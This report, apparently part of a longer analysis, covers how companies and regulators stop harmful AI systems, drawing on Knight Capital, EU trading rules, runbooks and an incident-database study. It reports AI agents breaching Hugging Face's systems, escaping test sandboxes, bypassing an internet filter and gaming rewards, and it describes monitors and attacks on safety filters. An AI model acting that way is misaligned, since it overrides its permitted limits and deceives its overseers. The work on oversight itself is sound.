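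The earlier decisions probably mattered more than the slow attribution. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs. On 27 June, detection worked, but people decided not to stop the run. OpenAI halted its tests on 5 July, then restarted them two days later without understanding what the agents had been doing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the leaders handling the July incident did not know about the message board, although another team had noticed agents using it in May. Stopping on 27 June might have prevented the intrusion, but only if the company had kept the tests off until it understood the problem.

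The incident is better evidence of how companies stop agents than of how often customers' agents misbehave. In its own later tests, OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's normal software and instructions could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

OpenAI now has software that monitors its agents' reasoning and actions. The software is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page somebody at any hour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also building tools to end tests automatically when nobody answers the page, and to halt tests by type of agent or task.

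The rule about pausing is probably the most valuable change. Staff now need a good reason to let a suspicious run continue, whereas in June they could let it continue because they saw no need to stop it. But an agent would still have an hour to act if both half-hours were used in full. On 11 July, the busiest day in noze's account, the agents took 7,677 actions, an average of about 320 an hour.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but during the investigation the company improved its monitors' ability to recognise this kind of behaviour, so the claim is weaker evidence of how well they would detect something new.

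*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that Anthropic introduced after finding that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. The classifier detects when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly gets internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Previously, Anthropic had mostly relied on automated reviews of a sample of test records afterwards. It now also asks outside testers to use live monitoring that ends a test when the model goes beyond the permitted targets or actions.

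Anthropic's approach is faster because it stops the agent without waiting for a person. It suits tests, where a false alarm usually means running the test again. Ending a customer's task this way without a recovery program would be riskier, since the agent might be halfway through a payment.

These measures work only for a company that controls the agent or the place where it runs. Researchers have also studied signals that a website could use to halt a visiting agent. Lee, Kim and Park (2026) found in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* that these signals did not always work, that their success depended heavily on the model, and that they also disrupted harmless agents.

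## Who may order a stop, and how often one happens

Two weeks before OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems, on-call staff traced an alert to the right test but advised that there was no need to stop it. A faster switch would not have changed that advice, so a company also has to decide in advance who may order a stop and what would justify one.

Perez asks four questions about any arrangement for stopping a system: what somebody can stop, who may stop it, what evidence is enough, and whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence. In the June dispute over Fable 5, nobody doubted that Anthropic could cut off access, but the company and the government disagreed on the other three questions.

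Deciding who may stop a system also means checking who is asking, because attackers can exploit a stop command that anyone can fake. Perez cites a case in which a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner and gave it orders. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The best-documented example of a company that could not decide to stop comes from share trading. On 1 August 2012, software at Knight Capital, a US broker, made unwanted share trades for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), from the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what happened.

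Knight used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. The router still contained old code that Knight had not used since 2003. In 2005, programmers moved the part that counted how many shares the router had traded, so the old code could no longer detect when an order was complete. In July 2012, a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. The new code reused a setting that had once activated the old code, so the setting activated the old code on the eighth server. The router then sent millions of orders in response to 212 customer orders.

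Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails naming the router and an error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, senior staff noticed large positions building up in one account. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The screen the senior staff were watching didn't display the limits or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

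Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had bought and $3.15 billion it had sold without owning. A rough average shows how little time a person had to react:

$6.65 billion ÷ 2,700 seconds ≈ $2.5 million a second

At that rate, the account would have passed its $2 million limit in about a second. An automatic limit of $100 million for the whole firm would have taken effect after about 41 seconds. The actual rate surely varied, but either limit would have taken effect long before people could have met to order a stop.

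Knight had no procedure for such an incident. Its technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading, and removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. That activated the old code on those servers too and made things worse. The team should have disconnected the router first and investigated afterwards. But the router normally handled at least 1% of all trading in listed US shares, so a technician would understandably hesitate to disconnect it on a guess. The SEC concluded that technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

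One of the firm's trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when they reached a set loss, but the router had no such protection.

### Trading rules before and after the loss

Knight already had a legal duty to control this risk. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010, and brokers had to comply with its first requirements from July 2011, more than a year before the loss. The rule requires brokers to block orders that would exceed preset financial limits or are plainly mistaken. They must also review these controls every year, and the chief executive must certify them.

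Knight's staff had concluded that the firm complied. According to the SEC, their assessment mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, the firm lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk used leftover test data in the live market. Knight fixed that problem but did not look for others like it. A company that keeps a list of its AI safeguards could easily make the same mistake of confirming that each one works without considering what would happen if the AI system malfunctioned.

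Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of the trading loss, so other firms probably learned more from the loss. Knight's successor company said it had since added alerts, an emergency response centre and automatic shutdowns at set thresholds, according to City AM's *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake* (2013).

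Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a firm that trades by algorithm to have "kill functionality", the ability to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all exchanges. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader or client behind each order, which makes it possible to cancel only the orders from a particular algorithm, trader or client.

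By itself, this would have done little for Knight. Cancelling an open order doesn't reverse a completed trade, and Knight's router completed about 4 million of them. The router would also have gone on sending new orders. The rest of the regulation would have helped more, because it covers the people and procedures around the switch:

| Part of a stop | What the EU regulation requires |
|---|---|
| Access to the switch | Compliance staff can use it, or can always reach somebody who can |
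| Detection | Alerts appear within five seconds of the event |
| Independent judgment | A risk team that doesn't answer to the trader monitors the same activity |
| Contact in an emergency | The firm tests how staff reach each other, including outside trading hours |
| Automatic cut-off | A system switches off after a set number of repeated executions |
| Restart | Only a designated member of staff can switch that system on again |
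| Safe state | The firm can shut an algorithm down without causing disorderly trading |
| Drills | The firm tests its arrangements every year |

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) gives exchanges their own kill function. They can use it when a member asks for help because it can't delete its own orders, when the order book contains mistaken duplicates, or after the exchange or an authority suspends trading. A model's host could similarly revoke a deployer's key at the deployer's request, for example if the furniture shop lost control of its own software.

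Limits are easier to set for trading than for generative AI. An order has a price and a quantity, so a trading firm can set its limit in dollars, but nobody has an equally good unit for bad advice or flattery. Trading's rules about who controls the kill switch, how to reach them and who may restart the system don't depend on such a unit, so an AI company could adopt them almost unchanged.

### Writing the decision down in advance

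Engineers call the written instructions for handling an incident a runbook. A useful one lets a tired person act at three in the morning without having to work out the company's policy. For the furniture shop, part of it might look like this:

| Signal | What the person on call does, without asking | Who must agree to a restart |
|---|---|---|
| Three customers report the same false promise of a refund | Switches off refunds and leaves the chat running | The support manager |
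| Filter alarms stay at five times their normal rate for two minutes | Sends all chats to a fixed message | An engineer who has found the cause |
| The chatbot encourages a customer to harm themselves | Takes the chatbot offline and displays a crisis line | Two people, one from outside the product team |
| The purchasing agent uses a credential that nobody gave it | Freezes the agent, revokes its access and cuts its network | The head of security and the owner |

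The runbook should name the person on call and a deputy for every hour of the week. If a small company can't staff nights, the software could switch to the fixed message automatically and keep showing it until someone arrives in the morning.

The person on call needs the power to stop the system without senior approval. Suppose the shop required three managers to agree, and each answered the phone within ten minutes nine times out of ten. All three would answer only 73% of the time:

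0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73

If any one of the three managers could order the stop alone, somebody would answer 99.9% of the time. Both figures assume that the managers' absences are unrelated, which is not true when they all attend the same event, but the gap between the two rules is large.

Unlike a stop, a restart should require two reviewers to agree, because speed usually matters less once the harm has stopped. If each reviewer would miss an unrepaired fault one time in ten, and they judged independently, both would miss it only one time in a hundred. They should also have to name the cause or explain why it is safe to continue without knowing it. OpenAI had no such requirement when it resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

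Thresholds need to be specific enough that two people would read them the same way. For example, "three complaints about the same false promise" is less open to argument than "serious harm". A threshold can also draw on patterns that no single step reveals. Perez describes a study of agents that drifted towards a violation through small, sensible-looking steps. A simple monitor caught about 95% of the violations, on average nearly four steps before they happened. That would be enough warning for software to pause an agent, but rarely enough for a person to read the log and decide whether to pause it.

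People are poor at watching for rare events because their attention fades, and they tend to defer to a machine even when it is wrong. Perez cites Green's review of 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, which concluded that the policies rely on checks people can't perform. The person on call should therefore respond to alerts instead of watching a screen as Knight's managers did.

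That person also needs protection. Legal scholars use the term "liability sponge" for a human who absorbs the blame for a machine without real control over it. If the shop disciplines somebody for a stop that proves unnecessary, the next person will wait until they are certain. A written threshold helps because an employee who followed it can cite it in their defense.

As with an agent's logs, staff should save the evidence before anyone repairs the system: the versions that were running, the relevant conversations, and the time and reason for each decision. Knight's staff couldn't quickly trace the positions in the account because they came from several sources. EU trading firms must record when each important software change happened, what it was, who made it and who approved it. With that record, an engineer can start by checking what changed that morning.

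Drills test all of this together. The shop could set off a fake alarm on a Sunday night and time how long the person on call takes to notice it, decide what to do, and switch off a test copy of the chatbot. The first drill often reveals a simple problem, such as an expired password or a phone number that belongs to a former employee. The EU regulation also requires stress tests at twice the highest message volume of the past six months. Such tests make sense for AI services too, because a stop that works when traffic is light may fail when the servers are overloaded.

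### What the developers have promised

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish safety frameworks, which set out what they will do as their models become more dangerous. Perez compared the current versions and found that none provides for halting a model that is already running.

According to one reading, Anthropic's policy of July 2026 commits the company to delay development and deployment "as needed" in two of three scenarios about its competitors. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 commits it to halt further development of a model that reaches the highest danger level, "Critical", until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind's framework of April 2026 provides for withholding a model if the company judges, before release, that the remaining risk is unacceptable. Microsoft's more general standard from 2022 addresses operations more directly by telling developers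 to describe how they would roll back a system or turn off features, and how long each would take to reach every endpoint. But it assumes that these abilities exist and doesn't require anyone to build them.

OpenAI has nonetheless halted running models several times in 2026. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a pause in internal access to a model built for long tasks, after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI paused inference (running trained models) for some of the riskier work on its research computers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

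The largest pause came in September. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. It attributes the pause to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026) instead links the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. It reports that OpenAI will resume training only when the company is confident it has additional safeguards.

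The September announcement goes beyond what Perez found in the framework because it covers inference. It is unclear from the quoted words whether customers lost any functions, and the press reported it mainly as a pause in training. The announcement doesn't contradict Perez, who was writing about what the companies have committed to do. OpenAI can stop its models and is sometimes willing to, at considerable cost. But an outsider can't tell from the framework what would require it to stop again, and "confident" is a weak test for a restart when the company itself decides whether it has been met.

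A framework may also leave out a company's operating rules. These documents mostly concern catastrophic risks, and a company could have a good private runbook without mentioning it there. OpenAI already has one such rule, a 30-minute limit on deciding whether an alert is false. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the safety, security and research teams make that decision.

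The rule covers reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. In August, OpenAI extended it to all tool use by Astra, a newer model that it thought might be at the Critical level for hacking. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the inference computing it covers. The rule is close to what the SEC wanted from Knight, a clear instruction on when to disconnect. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI is also rewriting its framework, and the new version could include such a rule.

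Anthropic has also made stops that it did not announce at the time. According to Perez, it disclosed in August that it had rolled back some training of Mythos Preview in February, after finding that the model was gaming its rewards, and had frozen some of its training environments in April. Yet Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that, in the same month as OpenAI's two-week pause, Anthropic said its most capable models would need no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Both companies could be right, since they have different models and different evidence. But each decided for itself whether to pause, and no outside body had the authority to overrule either.

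### How often somebody stops a harmful system

Perez has also tried to measure how often anyone stops an AI system that is causing harm. He used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative. The May 2026 version contained 1,480 incidents dating back to 2003. He used 80 of these to develop his method, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classify the other 1,400. He resolved their disagreements by rules he had set beforehand and decided many of the hard cases himself. He then removed 187 incidents in which AI played only an incidental part, leaving 1,213.

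In 972 of them, or 80%, nothing stopped the system while it was causing harm. The 241 stops came about in five ways:

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A decision by the company or another private organisation | 76 | 32% |
| An order from a government agency | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 | 14% |
| A built-in technical cut-off | 32 | 13% |

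Built-in cut-offs, which halt a system in real time, were the rarest kind of stop. In a more typical case from 2016, Microsoft's chatbot Tay began producing racist and antisemitic posts, and the company took it offline within a day. Regulators can also order a stop, as California's Department of Motor Vehicles did in 2021 when it suspended the self-driving company Pony.ai's permit for driverless tests. Of the 41 court orders, 28 rested on public law, such as constitutional or human rights claims, and 13 on private claims, such as contract or negligence.

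A stop is hard to distinguish from a late reaction. In 2016, a security robot ran into a small child in a Silicon Valley shopping mall and then resumed its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but the incident counts as "no stop" because the harm was already complete. Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018, after one of its cars killed a pedestrian, counts as a stop. The two cases seem very similar, and readers who classified them differently would get a somewhat different total.

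### What was missing when nobody did

The study classified none of the 972 incidents without a stop as impossible to stop even in principle. In 340 of them, somebody had a switch or a legal power to stop the system and didn't use it. Together with the 241 stops, this suggests that when a stop was available, somebody used it only about two times in five. A named person, a clear threshold and the authority to act could make the most difference in those 340 cases.

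In the other 632 incidents, no stop existed, although one was possible. The study divided these into cases where somebody would have had to invent or build the technology and cases where it existed but nobody had the legal or institutional authority to use it or require its use. Perez's example of missing authority is COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending. Critics documented its errors and racial skew, but no institution was responsible for suspending it.

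Overall, authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126. That fits Ansari's finding that 15 of 20 ways to monitor, verify or control models in use already have commercial technology behind them. But the balance depends heavily on the harm:

| Type of harm | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
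| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

The largest single group among the 51 physical cases consists of 18 chatbots and other conversational systems. Cars and robots together account for 24. The conversational systems took no physical action, but people came to harm after talking to them, mostly through self-harm or bad medical advice. The study classified these cases as lacking a technical means of stopping the conversation in time.

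The number is small and comes from an exploratory analysis that Perez had not planned. He also sorted the systems by incident title. Even so, the result matches companies' reports that software often misses or underestimates signs of a crisis in conversations. A person with full authority to stop a chat can't use it if they aren't alerted to the danger.

The same split appears for autonomy. Technology was missing in 30 of the 35 cases that involved agentic systems, which Perez defines to include self-driving cars and patrolling robots, but in only 71 of the 538 that involved simple tools. Yet people stopped agentic systems in 32% of incidents, compared with 18% for simple tools. The study can't explain this difference. It may be that driverless cars need permits, so an agency already has the power to suspend them. Only six of the 30 technical gaps involved software agents, so the figures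 offer little guidance about purchasing agents or coding assistants.

### Weaknesses in the figures

The two language models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of incidents, which sounds better than it is. Most incidents had no stop, so two careless coders who nearly always answered "no stop" would also agree most of the time. A measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (actual agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

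Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.46 for what stopped the system, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement about 63% of the time. On whether a stop had been possible, the models agreed in only 60% of cases, with a kappa of 0.32. The division into 340 and 632 is therefore fairly uncertain. Perez also rechecked 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, chosen mostly because they were difficult, and changed five.

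The finding that authority was missing more often than technology also depends on how Perez classified deepfakes and similar content spread through online platforms. He counted them as cases of missing authority because, in his view, victims mainly lacked a legal remedy that worked across borders. But he also accepts that nobody can reliably screen such content in advance, which is a technical problem. Reclassifying all 236 informational cases as missing technology would cut the overall share missing authority from 80% to 43%. That would be an extreme correction, but the contrast between physical and other harms is more reliable than the overall total.

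The most serious problem is that the database contains only reported incidents. Suppose companies have 1,000 dangerous faults and quickly stop 600 of them. If only 5% of those 600 become public, the database gains 30 stops. If half of the other 400 become public, it gains 200 incidents without a stop. Stops would then make up 13% of the records, although companies had stopped 60% of the faults. These numbers are invented and show only how large the distortion could be. Perez acknowledges the problem and notes that an interrupted near miss would count as a stop if it reached the database. But the database doesn't label near misses consistently, so nobody can use it to work out how many successful stops are missing.

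## The costs of stopping too late and too readily

In 340 of the incidents that Perez studied, somebody could have stopped a harmful system and didn't. Some of these people may have feared stopping it needlessly. A needless stop costs money and can hurt people who depend on the service, so anyone unsure whether the harm is real has to weigh those risks against the risk of letting the harm continue.

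### A rule for when to stop

Let p be the probability that the harm is real, L the loss if it is real and the system keeps running, and C the cost of a needless stop. Leaving the system running has an expected cost of p × L. Stopping it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, because the stop is needless only if the harm isn't real. So stopping is cheaper when:

p × L > (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to:

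p > C ÷ (C + L)

Suppose a retailer's chatbot could cause $10 million of losses, and a needless day offline would cost $0.5 million in sales. The threshold is 0.5 ÷ 10.5, or about 4.8%. At that threshold, the retailer should accept about 20 needless stops for each justified one. (A justified stop loses sales too. Counting them raises the threshold only to 5%.)

The threshold moves a long way with C. These figures are illustrative:

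| Measure, for one day | Cost if needless | Loss it prevents | Act when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throttle one feature | $20,000 | $9 million | 0.2% |
| Take an ordinary product offline | $0.5 million | $10 million | 4.8% |
| Take offline a model that hospitals or banks depend on | $40 million | $10 million | 80% |

A 1% suspicion therefore justifies the throttle but neither of the full stops.

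The table compares each measure with doing nothing, but a retailer that can throttle should compare a full stop with throttling. The full stop might waste an extra $480,000 and would prevent only $1 million more in losses, so it is worthwhile when p exceeds 0.48 ÷ 1.48, or about 32%. The best argument for building graduated responses is that a retailer with a throttle can keep most of the service running until the suspicion reaches 32%, while one with only an on-off switch should take the chatbot offline at 5%.

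### Where the rule breaks down

The rule needs an estimate of L, and often nobody has a good one. If estimates range from $1 million to $1 billion, the retailer's threshold ranges from 33% to 0.05%. For a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the threshold would be 0.00005%, which no monitor can distinguish from zero, so the retailer would have to stop at every rumour. For such harms, a company does better to name in advance the events that trigger a stop regardless of the estimated probability, such as an agent leaving its test environment.

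The rule also assumes that whoever decides bears both costs. If outsiders bear 95% of a $10 million loss, the company risks only $0.5 million by carrying on. Its private threshold is then 50%, which is ten times too high.

A government can have the opposite bias and stop a model too readily, because it may be blamed for an attack but doesn't bear the losses from a shutdown. CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, says the order against Fable 5 came without warning or a transition period and hurt the people who defend computer systems. A group of security leaders made a similar complaint in an open letter, according to the law firm Steptoe.

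The rule also treats the decision as final, though evidence often improves within minutes. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the harm is real, in which case it costs $30,000 a minute, and a ten-minute check would show whether it is. Taking the retailer's product offline for the day has an expected cost of $400,000, while leaving it running during the check has an expected cost of $60,000. Pausing it for ten minutes costs less than $3,000, if lost sales are proportional to time. Pausing is clearly best here, but for some systems even a short pause is expensive. If the pause left agents' work half finished and the repairs cost $100,000, leaving the product running during the check would be cheaper.

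### When the safety check itself fails

If a filter crashes or stops responding, a system that fails open lets requests through unchecked, while one that fails closed blocks them all.

An outage on 18 November 2025 at Cloudflare, whose network sits in front of about 20% of the world's websites, showed both the appeal and the danger of failing closed. Prince (2025) explains in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* that the trouble began when a change to a database's permissions put duplicate entries in a file used to detect bots, doubling the file's size. According to The Day After AI's *Cloudflare Outage*, Cloudflare's newer software hit a size limit and returned errors. Its older software kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so any website that used the scores was acting on false information.

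A Cloudflare outage affected ChatGPT and Claude, among other services. Cloudflare (2025) reports about two hours and ten minutes of significant failures. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025) gives five and a half hours, probably because that figure includes the time to full recovery.

On 5 December, Cloudflare caused an outage when it used a kill switch to turn off a rule. It had used the switch safely several times before, but never on a rule of this type. Cloudflare says the switch correctly skipped the rule, but later code tried to read the rule's result, which didn't exist, and crashed. The bug had gone unnoticed for years. The outage affected 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes.

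Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) still strongly supports kill switches, because systems always end up doing something unexpected. That seems right, but the outage shows that a company has to test a switch on every kind of thing it might need to turn off. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals in which 79% lacked a tested way to shut down an active AI agent. The survey came from Kiteworks, which sells data security software and so benefits from such a finding.

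Whether a filter should fail open or fail closed depends on how much damage a harmful reply would do. Suppose a filter breaks for ten minutes on a service that handles 1,000 requests a second, 0.1% of them harmful. Failing open lets through 600 harmful requests, and failing closed refuses 599,400 harmless ones. Failing closed is better only if one harmful reply does more damage than 999 refusals, which is surely true of instructions for a nerve agent but not of an insult.

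Failing closed also makes the service less reliable. If the model and the filter each work 99.5% of the time and fail independently, users get an answer only 99% of the time. After its December outage, Cloudflare said it would replace fail-closed logic in critical components, according to Converge Digest. That change makes sense for a bot check, but an AI company shouldn't copy it for a weapons filter. Instead of failing open or closed, the company could fall back on the last working version of the filter, or on a weaker model that needs less filtering.

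### Automatic or human triggers

An automatic trigger is faster than a person but makes more mistakes, and which matters more depends on C. If a person takes 20 minutes to decide on a stop and the harm again costs $30,000 a minute, the delay costs $600,000 in each real incident. If software stops the product instead, a false alarm takes it offline for the 20 minutes a person needs to review the case and restore service. That costs the retailer about $7,000, so the automatic stop saves money as long as there are fewer than about 86 false alarms for every real incident.

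For a model that hospitals or banks depend on, the same false alarm costs about $556,000. An automatic stop is then worthwhile only if false alarms barely outnumber real incidents, which few monitors could achieve. The software should instead throttle the risky function and page a person, who decides what else to do.

### The switch as a target

Anyone who can trigger a stop can use it to do harm. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) makes this kind of objection to switches that Congress might require, but the objection applies equally to switches that companies build for themselves.

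An attacker can block a user's access without controlling the kill switch by triggering false alarms. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) describes attacks that make a safety filter block a legitimate user's requests, by slipping adversarial text into the user's prompts or by corrupting the data used to fine-tune the filter. The researchers tested this only on local computers. They say a user could remove the hidden trigger by inspecting their own software and configuration files. This is easy enough for someone who suspects an attack, but a user who assumes the filter is just strict is unlikely to check.

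Insiders are harder to guard against, because a company needs to let one person order a stop quickly. A dismissed engineer whose password still works could use that power out of spite. One solution is to let a single person's stop lapse after an hour unless a second person confirms it. For the retailer, this would limit the damage from a malicious stop to about $21,000. But a harmful system would also restart if nobody confirmed the stop, so a stop for severe harm should stay in force until somebody reviews it.

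Political pressure is the hardest kind of misuse to prove. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), law professor Rozenshtein calls the effect of the Fable 5 order a "global kill switch" and says it was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. He thinks the government most likely relied on a type of letter that takes effect immediately, without public consultation. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable, while Anthropic considered it minor.

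The order invites suspicion because the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on rival models with comparable hacking ability, and because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was already in a court fight with Anthropic, celebrated it. But Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, thinks the order may reflect a legitimate security concern and warns against reading it as a deliberate move against Europe or other allies. Steptoe notes that Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, agreed with the administration.

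The evidence doesn't establish the motive for the order, and without a published standard nobody can check whether the government would have treated another company the same way. R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, asks whether the government will act on any reported vulnerability, no matter who reports it. If so, a company's rivals have good reason to look for one. Days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive had argued that the government should be able to block a dangerous model, but on the basis of third-party assessment and with protection against political favouritism.

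### What outages have cost

Ordinary outages give some idea of C, because customers lose the service whatever the reason. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled 5,868 incidents at 30 AI and infrastructure providers from January 2025 to October 2026. At 17 companies that make their own models, 709 disruptions affected developers and lasted between an hour and a day. Anthropic's added up to 838 hours and OpenAI's to 887, or roughly 5% of the period for each. Many were partial: errors rose, but some requests still got through.

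Disruptions also seem to be getting more common. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports an analysis of days on which complaints about an AI app exceeded ten times its usual level. Four major apps had six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 a year later, of which Claude accounted for 39. Some of the worst outages were at OpenAI:

| Date | What failed | How long |
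|---|---|---|
| 10 June 2025 | ChatGPT and the video tool Sora | More than 10 hours |
| July 2026 | ChatGPT, Codex and the service for developers, in the fourth disruption in four days | A few hours |
| 3 September 2026 | ChatGPT and Codex, after a routing error | Several hours |

The first two entries come from *ChatGPT Down?* and the third from *Is ChatGPT Down?*, both published by International Business Times Australia. In July, users got an error label ending in "circuit_open", which suggests a circuit breaker had cut off a failing component. Claude and Grok also had problems on 3 September.

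User complaints are a rough guide to what has failed. International Business Times Australia reported that a fault at OpenAI on 1 December 2026 affected only the pages and tools that show customers their usage, yet more than 80% of the complaints at the time were about ChatGPT.

Wu's study is the most careful evidence of what customers do when a model is disrupted. It followed people who write automated trading programs for Ethereum, a public blockchain that records both new programs and trades. On the day of an eight-hour disruption at Anthropic or OpenAI, the number of accounts releasing a new trading program fell to 67% of normal. Releases picked up on the third day, though this could be chance, and the four-day total was down about 15%. Programs already in use kept trading at 99% of their normal rate, because they don't call a language model while they trade. So customers who use AI to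 build something can mostly postpone the work, but a support chatbot can't, because it needs the model for every reply.

The closest precedent for a government-ordered stop is Italy's one-month ban on ChatGPT in 2023. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that programmers' output fell only briefly. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a study of more than 36,000 developers in Italy and elsewhere in Europe, found that the effect depended on experience. It also notes that people could easily get around the ban with virtual private networks, but that doing so took time away from their work. *Beyond Code* (2025) describes the Italian evidence as showing no significant overall effect, with less experienced users doing better without ChatGPT.

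Investors reacted more strongly. Mirova, an asset manager, summarises a study in which shares in the Italian companies most exposed to generative AI underperformed similar European shares by about 8.7% during the ban. Share prices reflect fears as well as lost work, and nobody knew how long the ban would last, so the 8.7% figure probably overstates what the month-long ban cost.

When a tool becomes unavailable, employees also improvise. Built In's *What the ChatGPT Outage Reveals About How Workers Use It* warns that staff who were using ChatGPT against company policy will look for another tool on their own, and may fall for a fake message offering access. After the Cloudflare outage, Krebs on Security (2025) advised companies to ask whether anyone had moved work to personal devices or opened accounts "just for now", and whether those changes had become permanent.

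### Surviving a cut-off upstream

A deployer can't prevent its supplier from failing or withdrawing a model, but it can prepare. The first step is an inventory of which processes use which model, as a security executive told ITPro. The main preparations are these:

| Preparation | What it covers | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| An older model from the same developer | The withdrawal of one model | Testing the product on both | An outage takes down both models |
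| A second supplier | An outage or withdrawal at the first | Another contract, and prompts and tests for another model | Both suppliers depend on the same network |
| Stored answers | Common questions | Keeping the answers up to date | Unusual requests get no help |
| A manual procedure | Urgent cases | Trained staff with time to spare | Staff can't keep up |

The older model is the cheapest fallback. It would have been enough in June, because Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's other models stayed available, but it would not have helped in a full outage.

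A second supplier reduces downtime less if some outages affect both suppliers. Model providers aim to be available 99% to 99.5% of the time, according to tianpan.co (2026), a practitioner's blog. At 99%, a service is down for about 88 hours a year. If two suppliers failed independently, both would be down at the same time for less than an hour a year. If a fifth of their outages had a shared cause, as those on 18 November 2025 did, both would be down for about 18 hours. In that case, if the furniture shop loses $200 for every hour its chatbot is offline, the second supplier would save it about $14,000 a year, which would justify spending $10,000 a year on it but not $20,000.

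A manual procedure can rarely replace the whole service. Suppose the shop's chatbot handles 600 conversations a day, and a person needs six minutes for each. Replacing it would take 60 hours of work a day, but two support workers have 15 hours between them, enough for 150 conversations. The shop should therefore decide beforehand which customers to help first, perhaps those with a payment problem or a delivery due that day. The rest could leave a message.

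The shop also has to test its fallback. It could switch off the main model for an hour every quarter, at a quiet time, and let the second model serve real customers. Service would be slightly worse for that hour, but the test should reveal any prompts that the second model misreads.

Automatic switching between suppliers can undo a safety stop. If the first supplier blocks a request for help with a poison, the shop's software might simply send it to the second, whose filters may be weaker. The software should switch after an error but never after a refusal. A withdrawn model is harder to handle because it may look just like a broken one, and Wu found that 95% of suppliers' status reports give no cause. A person at the shop should therefore find out why a model has disappeared before the shop relies on a replacement for anything risky.

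Good fallbacks also make it easier to justify stopping a dangerous model. If the hospitals and banks in the first example had a fallback that cut the cost of a needless stop from $40 million to $2 million, the threshold for stopping would fall from 80% to about 17%.

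## Laws that require a way to stop

Most of the preparations described so far are voluntary. Perez surveyed 40 instruments that govern AI, including statutes, technical standards and company policies, and found a binding stop requirement in only seven. Three of these, from the EU, Korea and Vietnam, apply to a running AI system. The other four apply to something around the system, such as a licence or the provision of a service.

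These totals understate how common stop requirements are in law. Thirteen of the 40 are similar American state laws on companion chatbots, and another 12 are international texts, technical standards and company policies, most of which are not binding. Of the remaining 15, nearly half contain a binding stop requirement. The survey also leaves out laws on particular activities, such as the driving laws regulators have used to take self-driving cars off the road.

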